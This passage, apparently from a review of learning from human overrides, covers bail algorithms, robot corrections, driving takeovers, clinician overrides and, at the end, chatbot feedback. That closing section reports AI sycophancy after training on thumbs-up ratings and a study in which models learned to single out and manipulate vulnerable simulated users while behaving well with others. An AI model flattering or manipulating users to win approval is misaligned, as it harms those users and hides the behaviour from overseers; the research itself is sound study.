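A court could try to give more discretion to the judges who use it well, but it would need to know who they are. The bail study could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify which ones did.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) suggest a gentler version for quantities such as the length of an operation. People estimate how far their private information should move the forecast, and the algorithm takes that adjustment as an input. For example, a surgeon reports that a patient will take 20 minutes longer than expected from the records, and the algorithm learns from past cases how much weight to give such reports. This avoids the errors that arise when people combine their information with the forecast themselves, giving each a constant weight.

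### Setting limits in advance

Chen and colleagues analyse a different division of labour, in which the person sets a limit beforehand and overrides the algorithm only when it goes past the limit. Their example is a petrol station. Software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and refuses to go above $5.00. The final price is the lower of the two:

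final price = min(algorithm's price, manager's cap)

The cap matters only when the algorithm recommends a price above it. If the cap is never below the best price, it can only help, but a very high cap hardly ever applies. A cap below the best price will sometimes block a correct recommendation.

Chen and colleagues first show that a fixed cap usually stops being useful as a sound algorithm gets more data. Suppose the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging past observations that typically vary by 20 units. With 100 observations, a cap is sure to help if, when it is too low, it is typically off by no more than 1.4 units. With 10,000 observations, that margin shrinks to 0.14 units, and few managers know their market that precisely.

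The cap remains useful when the algorithm has a flaw that more data won't fix. Suppose the petrol software has no record of competitors' prices. In the past, when this station raised its price, the station around the corner usually did too, so few customers switched. The software therefore underestimates how many customers a higher price would lose and recommends too high a price, however many years of sales data it has. Matching the competitor's lower price then increases revenue, unless the competitor is charging far too little. Chen and colleagues show that limits can also help when the software uses the wrong relationship between price and demand, or when its data contain errors.

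To set a useful limit, a manager needs a rough idea of the range that contains the right answer and some reason to think the software can recommend something outside it. She doesn't need to know which recommendations are wrong. At Zalando, however, managers seem to have added value by going beyond limits that restricted the software too tightly, so a company should test its limits as well as its overrides.

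### Recommending only where people err

An algorithm can also avoid bad overrides by withholding advice that people would be wrong to follow or likely to reject. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and the two together. The two together did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that developers usually design recommendations as if people would simply follow them.

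In their model, the algorithm can recommend yes or no, or make no recommendation. The person follows a recommendation or ignores it, and decides alone when there is none. Suppose a manager assesses 100 job applicants. She correctly judges 90% of the 50 she has worked with, but only 60% of the 50 she hasn't. The algorithm correctly judges 80% of each group.

| Who gets a recommendation | Correct decisions if she follows all advice | Correct decisions if she follows half, at random |
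| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 75 | 75 |
| All applicants | 80 | 77.5 |
| Strangers only | 85 | 80 |

Advising her only about the strangers gives the best result in both columns, because it doesn't interfere with her local knowledge of the other 50. Advising her on everyone may do no harm if she is good at spotting which recommendations to reject, but it does harm when she follows bad advice about people she knows.

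McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best of their algorithms assumed that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. Participants who received its advice did better than people without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone.

This remedy needs the most information, because the designer has to know how people decide without advice, where they go wrong, and when they will follow a recommendation. Records of unaided decisions can show the first two, but only if the outcomes are known, so selective labels are a problem here too. In the hiring experiment, the researchers knew every applicant's true ability, which no employer does.

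Compliance is even harder to estimate, because it can change with the design. People may take the software more seriously if they hear from it only occasionally. Recommendations can also influence decisions by changing the risk to the person who makes them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and she suggests that they made leniency less risky for the judge. A judge who can point to the software if something goes wrong may follow advice she doubts. The designer can test how people respond to a new pattern of advice by giving it in some cases and withholding it in others at random, although this will sometimes withhold advice that would have helped.

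## Inferring what a person wants from a correction

In the bail study, the law specified what judges should prevent, so the researchers could count missed court dates and new arrests. When someone grabs a robot's arm as it carries coffee across the kitchen, their goal is less clear. They may want the cup lower, upright, or farther from their laptop, and the robot's software has to infer which from the grab.

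### Noisy choices

Most methods for doing this assume that people usually choose better options over worse ones, and do so more reliably when the difference is large:

P(person picks option c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(k)) over all options k

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, meaning how good it is by the person's own standards, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

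Suppose a courier can take the app's route or their own, and one of the two is better by one unit of reward. Under the formula, the chance of an override is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1) if the courier's route is better and 1 / (exp(β) + 1) if the app's route is better. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, exp(β).

| β | Overrides when the courier's route is better | Overrides when the app's route is better | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an override marks an error, if 20% of suggestions are wrong |
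| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 | 65% |

An app that assumes β = 2 for a courier whose β is really 0.2 will therefore treat nearly random choices as strong evidence.

The ratio also grows quickly with the stakes. If the routes differ by three units instead of one, the ratio is exp(3β), or about 400 at β = 2. The formula therefore assumes that people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. The Shanghai couriers don't fit this assumption well if they wanted to finish early, because going to the nearest stop first seems to have added a lot of time.

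*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many kinds of human feedback fit the formula. The designer has to specify which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. When someone can switch a robot off, their options are to press the button or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the motion so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the motion the robot had planned. Pressing the button therefore shows that the person preferred standing still to the plan, but it doesn't show what they would have liked the robot to do.

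A push reveals more because the person could have pushed in any direction and with any force. Each possible push stands for a different path, so by choosing one, the person passed over all the others.

A robot that reads the off switch this way can be misled when someone presses it as a precaution. The person may see a 1% chance that the arm will hit a child. If the robot compares standing still with the harmless motion it had planned, it will infer that the person disliked that motion. The general formula can avoid this error by using the average reward over everything the person thought might happen, but then the robot needs to know what they feared.

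The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst and learns the opposite of what the person wants. Likewise, if the app assumes the courier at the roadworks could have turned left, it will learn that the courier dislikes left turns.

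### From a push to new weights

Robot arms that work near people usually give way when somebody pushes them, then return to their planned path when the person lets go. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should learn from the push instead. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in full. The robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as the path's length and how close the cup it is carrying stays to the table. It knows the features but not the weights the person would give them.

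1. The robot plans the path with the highest score under its current weights and starts to follow it.
2. The person pushes the arm. The software bends the planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end fixed and spreading the change smoothly over the points in between. It treats the result as the path the person wanted.
3. It adds up each feature along the bent path and subtracts the total for the planned path.
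4. It changes each weight in proportion to that difference: new weight = old weight + α × (feature on bent path − feature on planned path), where α sets the speed of learning.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights, and the arm follows that.

Suppose "closeness to the table" adds up to 0.2 on the planned path and 0.6 on the bent one, and α is 0.5. The weight on closeness rises by 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip. It will also stay closer to a second table that nobody has pushed it towards. Google's route model used a similar comparison between the predicted path and the one people took, but it learned from completed trips.

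The formula in step 4 follows from the noisy-choice model after several approximations. One of its assumptions is that the bent path is better than the planned one. Losey and colleagues argue that a person stepping in to fix the robot's behaviour implies that its path was wrong. They therefore assume what the argument from override to error is supposed to show. This assumption is reasonable when someone pushes the arm deliberately, but not when someone stumbles against it.

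Even a deliberate push can change more than the person intended. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may also pull it slightly towards themselves, and the robot will learn that they want it closer to their body. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates only the feature the push changed most. A simulated clumsy person, who tended to pull the cup towards their body, had to correct the original version at 5.24 time steps on average and the new version at 3.56. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two versions performed equally well.

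They also tested learning on a real robot arm with ten people. In separate tasks, the participants had to teach the robot to keep a cup upright, carry it lower and avoid a laptop. In all three, they spent less time and effort pushing a robot that learned than one that returned to its original path. However, the researchers told them what to teach, so the experiment doesn't show how well the robot would learn people's own preferences.

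The method also treats each push as independent evidence. If someone pushes the cup away from a laptop and then down towards the table, the second push may partly correct a side effect of the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore presents a method in which the robot learns from the whole sequence of corrections.

### When the robot lacks the concept

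If the robot has no feature for keeping a cup upright, it can't learn that the person wants this. When they twist the arm to level the cup, they will probably also move it a little closer to the table or farther from it. The robot then changes the weight it gives to distance from the table, even though the person only meant to level the cup. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes one example in which this made the arm's path swing back and forth.

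Their remedy is to estimate β from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. For a push, the software calculates the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. It then compares the effort:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push))

Effort here is the square of the force, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose someone pushes straight down with an effort of 10, and the smallest push that would have lowered the cup as much has an effort of 9, so they wasted 1 unit. If they instead twisted the arm with an effort of 10 and lowered the cup only as much as a push with an effort of 1 would have, they wasted 9 units. The estimated β is then a ninth as large, which means the robot's known features explain the twist badly.

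The software turns β into a probability that the push concerned something the robot can represent, and multiplies the change in weights by roughly that probability. If the probability is 10%, a change of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.02. Bobu and colleagues worked out how β relates to this probability using pushes from people they had told what to correct. The software therefore needed information about what people intended, as well as their pushes, to learn to recognise unexplained ones.

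They tried the same idea on demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop. When a person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the software found the right weights and a moderately high β. When a simulated person perfectly demonstrated keeping the cup away from their body, for which the robot had no feature, the software gave every set of weights about the same probability and estimated a very low β.

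A low β can therefore mean that the person is careless, or that they are careful about something the robot can't represent. The robot learns little from the correction in either case. That is sensible if the person is careless. But in the second case, the third premise holds because the person has information the robot lacks, and the robot still ignores them.

An app might have data only on the length and duration of each route. Suppose a courier accepts ten routes past a primary school in the morning and rejects the same ten in the afternoon, when the children are leaving. The routes take equally long at both times, so the app can't account for the difference and estimates β at about zero, as if the courier were tossing a coin. But 20 coin tosses would produce this exact pattern only about once in a million times. Overrides should recur in similar situations if the person has a concern the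 app is missing, and be scattered if the person is careless. The app could find the pattern if it recorded the time of day and checked what its errors had in common.

A missing concept is harder to detect when the robot has many features, because one of them will often explain a correction by accident. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can then treat a missing concept as slight noise. They expect that only much more human input would reveal the error, since each correction may fit some set of weights even though no set fits them all. They also suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask when β is low. That seems better than discarding the correction, since the person may be able to name the missing concept in a few words.

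### Preferences and biases

β allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. A courier who always underestimates the time lost at traffic lights will make the same bad choice every day, and an app that assumes random mistakes will conclude that the courier likes traffic lights. The app could try to learn the bias and the preference together, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate them. Their argument has five premises.

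1. What people do depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. The second part, which the authors call the planner, contains all of a person's skill and bias.
2. Observation can show at most what the person would do in every situation.
3. Any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.
4. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
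5. The sensible explanation is more complicated, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

So even someone who knew everything a person would do, and preferred simple explanations, could not work out what that person wants.

The third premise holds because, for any wants, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the observed behaviour. For the fourth, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations need programs only slightly longer than one for the behaviour itself. Each implies a different conclusion about what a courier's override shows.

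| Explanation | What an override would show |
| --- | --- |
| The courier wants exactly what they do, and always succeeds | The suggestion was wrong |
| The courier wants nothing, and acts by reflex | Nothing |
| The courier wants the opposite of what they do, and always fails | The suggestion was right |

The noisy-choice formula has the same problem, because it depends only on β × r. If we reverse the sign of both, the product doesn't change. A person who reliably picks what they like is then indistinguishable from one who reliably picks what they hate.

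The fifth premise has the weakest support. Armstrong and Mindermann point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a person would have to include such details. They also note that people disagree about what is rational. But they present the premise as a conjecture and admit that what counts as simple depends on the programming language. Even without this premise, the argument would leave a serious problem, because reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another explanation that is about equally simple.

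They illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only four tens can beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, since Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has them.

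Armstrong and Mindermann agree that, in practice, we could tell Alice wants the money if she calls only with the better hand when she knows Bob's cards. But they argue that we could tell only because we already assume a great deal about people, such as that they don't systematically act against their own wishes. They call these normative assumptions and propose finding a small set of them that lets a machine infer the rest. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the mirror image in the noisy-choice formula.

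It may also be possible to learn biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) attempts this, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it "a promising first try" in a later version of their paper. As they describe it, the method starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes, so it still depends on an assumption about the initial planner.

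Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how accurate such assumptions have to be. They prove that a small bias designed to do harm can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. But they also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, a roughly correct model of human bias is enough to infer roughly what people want.

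Knowing a person's bias can make it easier to infer what they want. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so a robot that knows the person is an optimist can learn which reward that is.

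Another reply is to use evidence other than choices. An operator can ask couriers why they left the route. For an artificial Alice, we could read the program to see whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This helps, but what people say is also behaviour, so we have to assume that they are mostly sincere and know their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

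An operator can often use outcomes to judge whether a suggestion was wrong without knowing what the person wanted. If the employer cares about delivery time, the operator can compare how long the two routes take, and the courier's wishes don't matter. The bail study worked this way. But somebody has to choose the goal, and for a robot in a person's own kitchen, the goal is whatever that person wants. The problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe therefore mostly affects the second premise of the argument from override to error, that the person pursued the goal by which others judge the system.

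### Learning from when people step in

A driver or a robot's supervisor watches continuously and decides when to take over. The simplest way to learn from this is to copy what the person did after taking control, but that assumes the person acted well and ignores the time when they didn't intervene. Jonathan Spencer and colleagues argued in 2020 that not intervening is also feedback, because if someone is watching and doesn't step in, the robot's action was probably good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, describe that work as using the periods without intervention to constrain the costs that the system learned for its actions. A lack of intervention doesn't show that the action was the best one, and it is only informative if the person was paying attention.

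In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) instead drop the assumption that the person acts well. They point out that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, but the car should learn to avoid getting into that situation, not to slam on the brakes. Their method gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to the earlier actions that led to the intervention.

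In simulations, they compared this with a standard method that copies the supervisor's actions. The table shows the results for the least skilled supervisors, on a scale where 100 is the score of a very good reference program.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | Copying the supervisor | Penalty, well-timed interventions | Penalty, random interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
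| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

The robots did far better than the supervisors who had trained them when the interventions were well timed. They did much worse with random interventions, so most of the useful information was in the timing. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds.

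But the simulated supervisors had unusually good judgement. They intervened about 95% of the time when the robot's action was clearly worse than their own, and about 5% of the time otherwise, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19. The child-welfare screeners had a ratio of about 1.3, and the radiologists reached 11.6 at best. When Luo and colleagues made the simulated supervisors worse at judging the robot's actions, the robot performed worse.

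A robot that learns to avoid interventions will also learn to avoid needless ones. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tested this with a simulated landing craft and supervisors who stepped in because of its vertical speed, even at speeds an expert pilot would use. The craft learned what the supervisors would tolerate, which was not the same as good flying. It approached the landing area very slowly and circled back for a second attempt if the first failed, though neither the expert nor the original program had flown like that.

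### Modelling the decision to intervene

Korkmaz and Bıyık try to model why people step in. Someone watching a robot move towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop will probably intervene. With a plastic jar they may not bother, because less can go wrong. In most cases they also have to decide before they see what the robot will do, so they rely on a prediction. The chance of an intervention is

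P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value they expect from the robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of intervening and Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, 1 becoming 84% and −1 becoming 16%. If the person's own action would be better by 2 and the effort is 1, they intervene 84% of the time. If the effort is 3, they do so only 16% of the time, and their silence says little about the robot.

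Effort can also explain why the couriers in the earlier examples override 60% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. Without effort, the two-option noisy-choice model with equal reward gaps would require those rates to add up to 100%. Subtracting an effort of 0.7 from the reward of overriding and setting β to 1.3 gives roughly 60% and 10%. The likelihood ratio for an override is then 6, compared with exp(1.3), or about 3.7, without the effort. Making overrides a little harder can make each one stronger evidence of an error, but it also makes an acceptance weaker evidence that the suggestion was right.

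MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's behaviour and one for what the person expects of the robot. In a test on a real arm, the robot had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its original program couldn't do. It succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of training, each with three attempts in which a person could step in. Methods that copied people's actions barely improved. In another study, with ten people, the model was better than an ordinary neural network at predicting when they would intervene.

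The simulated comparisons in the same paper are less convincing, because the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene. The model also assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately and decide whether to intervene based only on the present moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that real people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

### Takeovers as training data for cars

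Drivers step in for more varied reasons than the supervisors in these experiments. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier study of everyday driving in which most takeovers were voluntary. Drivers made them to adjust the car's behaviour to their own wishes, in situations unrelated to traffic. Those who did this more often were less satisfied with the system. Their takeovers were therefore good evidence that they disliked how the car drove, but not that it drove dangerously.

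Researchers sometimes ask people to intervene for several different reasons. In the experiment behind *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students supervised an automated driver and saw its predicted path on the screen. They were told to intervene when the path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. A record of the intervention alone doesn't show which of these three senses of "wrong" applied. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, recommends logging the action the system proposed, the action the person took, the trigger and the outcome. It also treats pulling a robot back from danger as a different kind of lesson from showing it how to finish the task.

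In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a driving system on 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They expected many of the takeovers to be flawed, because drivers sometimes step in too late and sometimes needlessly. Copying these takeovers teaches the car to swerve late or to avoid good manoeuvres.

For each moment in the recordings, they first collected alternative paths. Some were the driver's correction, moved up to 2.5 seconds earlier. Others were the car's plans and random variations on them, included in case the car had been right. They then trained a program to score the paths. For normal driving and after a takeover, they trained it to favour paths close to the one the car had followed. For the six seconds before a takeover, they trained it to score the recorded path lower than the alternatives in general, without labelling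 any particular alternative as better. Finally, they retrained the car's planner, replacing the recorded path with the top-scoring one only in those six seconds and only if its score was clearly higher, which was the case for about a third of the paths in that period.

They tested the result in simulated scenes rebuilt from other takeovers.

| Driving system | Scenes it passed |
| --- | --- |
| As originally deployed | 70.9% |
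| After copying the recorded driving | 75.3% |
| After the full method | 81.6% |

Copying the drivers helped overall, so even imperfect takeovers contained useful information. But when other cars cut in, copying them lowered the pass rate from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the full method raised it to 92.7%.

Ren and colleagues also tried training the scoring program on pairs in which the recorded path counted as better than the car's own plan. This is the most direct way to turn an override into a preference, but the car passed only 76.3% of scenes, compared with 81.4% of the same scenes with the full method. The recorded path often includes the last seconds of the car's bad driving and a late correction, so it's a poor example to follow. And because the driver interrupted the car's plan, no one knows how it would have turned out.

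The test has its own limits. The other road users in the simulation repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. All the scenes come from takeovers, so they can't show whether the car got worse at ordinary driving. The criteria the researchers name for passing a scene are a valid path and no collisions. But more than a third of the original takeovers concerned navigation, and a car can miss the turn its driver wanted without hitting anything.

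## What goes wrong when a system is trained on overrides

Companies often train reward models on the judgements of paid raters, who compare two answers and don't have to act on either. Singh and colleagues argue that clinicians' overrides make better training data. Clinicians are experts who know the patient and have to carry out their decision, and the patient's later health gives some evidence of whether they chose well. The data come from ordinary work, so nobody has to pay for them separately. Unlike raters, clinicians can also choose something the system would never have suggested. Modifications, such as a halved dose, are especially useful, because a bare rejection doesn't show whether the clinician objected to the drug, the dose or the timing.

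Singh and colleagues also expect overrides to become more informative as the system improves, because the remaining ones will concentrate on its blind spots. That is true only if clinicians also stop overriding its correct recommendations. In the earlier courier example, the couriers kept overriding correct suggestions, so their overrides became weaker evidence of an error as the app improved.

### Weighting overrides by skill

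Of the five causes of overrides, lack of capability is the most likely to mislead a reward model, because clinicians who can't carry out good advice reject it just as those who disagree with it do. Singh and colleagues therefore train a reward model, which scores each possible action for a patient, and a capability model, which estimates each clinician's skill in an area such as heart failure on a scale from 0 to 1. They fit the two models in turn.

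1. Keep the reward model fixed, and estimate each clinician's capability from how well the reward model predicts their responses.
2. Keep the capability estimates fixed, and refit the reward model, giving each response a weight of b₀ + b₁ × capability. (This weight plays the part of β in the noisy-choice formula.)
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.
4. Test the reward model on separate cases with known outcomes. If the actions it favours go with worse outcomes, discard it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable.

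Their main example is again the SGLT2 inhibitor, the heart-failure drug. In it, experienced internists on a platform with 50 clinicians might override the recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%, with an overall rate of 55%. These figures are hypothetical. The other numbers in the table are also assumptions. The group sizes produce the overall rate, and the weights are based on b₀ = 0.1 and b₁ = 1.

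| Clinicians | Number | Override rate | Capability | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced internists | 10 | 15% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mid-career nurse practitioners | 24 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Early-career nurse practitioners | 16 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose everyone receives the recommendation equally often, and those who override it refer the patient to a cardiologist. If every response counts equally, referral makes up 55% of the total. The result is suppression bias: the reward model ranks referral above the drug, and the system stops recommending the drug, even to the internists who would have accepted it 85% of the time. With the weights in the table, referral's share falls to 45%, and the drug ranks higher.

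But the correction has to be strong enough. If b₀ is 1 instead of 0.1, the weights are much closer together, referral still gets 51%, and the system still drops the drug. Singh and colleagues don't say how large b₀ and b₁ should be.

They also take the internists' 15% override rate to mean that the recommendation is correct for about 85% of the patients who trigger it, but an override rate isn't an error rate. If internists override 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, as the couriers did, they will override 15% overall when only 10% are wrong.

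The difference between internists and nurses might also have causes other than skill, such as different patients. Singh and colleagues suggest showing less experienced clinicians the relevant blood results and a dosing schedule next to the recommendation. The system could test whether skill matters by showing these to a random half of the nurses. If that half then overrode the drug recommendation much less often than the other half, lack of skill or confidence would be the likely reason.

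### When the two models confirm each other

The method estimates capability by how well the reward model predicts a clinician's choices, but the reward model is itself learned from those choices. In a simplified version of the example, the system starts by weighting all clinicians equally, as Singh and colleagues plan to do for the first four to eight weeks, and the reward model favours referral. The early-career nurses agree with it 80% of the time and the internists only 15%, so the nurses seem more capable. If each clinician's weight equals their rate of agreement, referral's share rises from 55% to 64% in the next round. The ranking doesn't change after that, so the estimates settle on the wrong answer.

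If the system instead starts by favouring the drug, the internists agree with it 85% of the time and the early-career nurses 20%. Referral's share is then 43%, and the estimates settle on the right answer. The same responses can therefore lead to either conclusion, depending on where the system starts. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They propose basing initial capability estimates on credentials and experience, which would help here, and they rely on patient outcomes to detect when a reward model has settled on the wrong ranking.

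Giving experts' overrides more weight doesn't help if the experts are wrong. Suppose the senior clinicians all trained at a hospital that avoided a certain drug for no good reason. Weighting by capability makes the reward model adopt their habit faster than counting everyone equally would, because clinicians who trained elsewhere have less influence. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias. They also warn that if experts override a recommendation more often for minority patients without a medical reason, the system could learn to treat those patients differently. Agreement among the experts can't reveal a bias they share, so Singh and colleagues recommend comparing the reward model with guidelines, other clinics and outcomes.

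Outcomes can mislead as well. If clinicians refer their sickest patients, referred patients will end up in hospital more often than others, and referral will look harmful even if it helped. Singh and colleagues insist on statistical methods that compare patients with similar records. But these methods can adjust only for what is in the record, and a clinician with local knowledge is acting on something that isn't. The adjustment is therefore least reliable for the overrides a system could learn the most from. Many outcomes are also missing, because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere. Hospital admissions and deaths are usually recorded, but a slow decline at home often isn't.

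### Recommendations that disappear

A reward model can also prevent the collection of evidence that would correct it. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. When the clinicians override the recommendation to refer, the reward model lowers the recommendation's score, and the system shows it less often. A patient who needed a cardiologist then gets worse, and the record contains no rejected recommendation that could explain why. Once the system stops showing the recommendation altogether, clinicians can no longer override it, or accept it and see the patient recover.

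Meanwhile, the override rate falls, the reward model predicts clinicians' choices well, and the capability estimates are stable. An operator watching only these figures would conclude the system was improving. The bail judge who detains everyone without a phone number is in the same position.

Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back low-rated recommendations and keeping track of what the system no longer recommends. If the system chose patients for these trials at random, their outcomes could be fairly compared with those of similar patients for whom the recommendation stayed hidden. Suppose 1,000 patients a month meet the criteria for a referral that the system has suppressed, and the system shows the recommendation for 20 of them. If referral reduces hospital admissions from 20% to 15%, the company would need about 400 trial patients, or 20 months, to have an 80% chance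 of detecting the difference.

That assumes clinicians follow the recommendation, but it disappeared because they overrode it. If they follow it only half the time, the difference between the groups also halves, and the trial needs more than four times as many patients. The company could save time by running the trial with clinicians who are willing and able to make the referral. It should also prioritize recommendations that guidelines support, because it is most likely to have suppressed those by mistake.

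### Thumbs up for flattery

Chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down isn't an override, since the user doesn't have to do anything else instead, but companies can train on it in much the same way. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and it began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

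OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

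Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings count for a fifth as much as the primary reward, the candid answer wins 8.8 to 7.8. If they count for half as much, the flattering answer wins 10.5 to 10, even though the underlying scores are the same.

OpenAI had also tested the update before release on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user test couldn't have revealed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. We can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment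 and had changed the model's memory and data at the same time.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot at Meta that differed only in how much weight they gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version that gave them a small weight received 9.7% more, and the version that gave them a larger weight received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Their tone became more bubbly, and too much training on hearts led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give hearts as they close a conversation. The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped.

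Feedback from a few susceptible users may be enough to teach a model worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

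However, people's preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human judgements between pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in many cases with good reason, because the user was right. It also matters a good deal whom a company asks, and how. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited from five countries to represent diverse values preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

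*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in open models after each stage of training. The largest increase generally came when the models learned to imitate example answers. Later preference training usually added little or nothing, although it raised one model's score on one test by 7.2 points.

Even a weak preference for agreement can grow in training, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It proves that sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. For example, if 20% of a model's answers flatter the user but 30% of its highest-scoring answers do, training the model to imitate its highest-scoring answers will make it flatter users more often. Whether this happens depends on both the ratings and the answers the model already gives, which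 may be why the studies find such different effects.

### Complaints in chat logs

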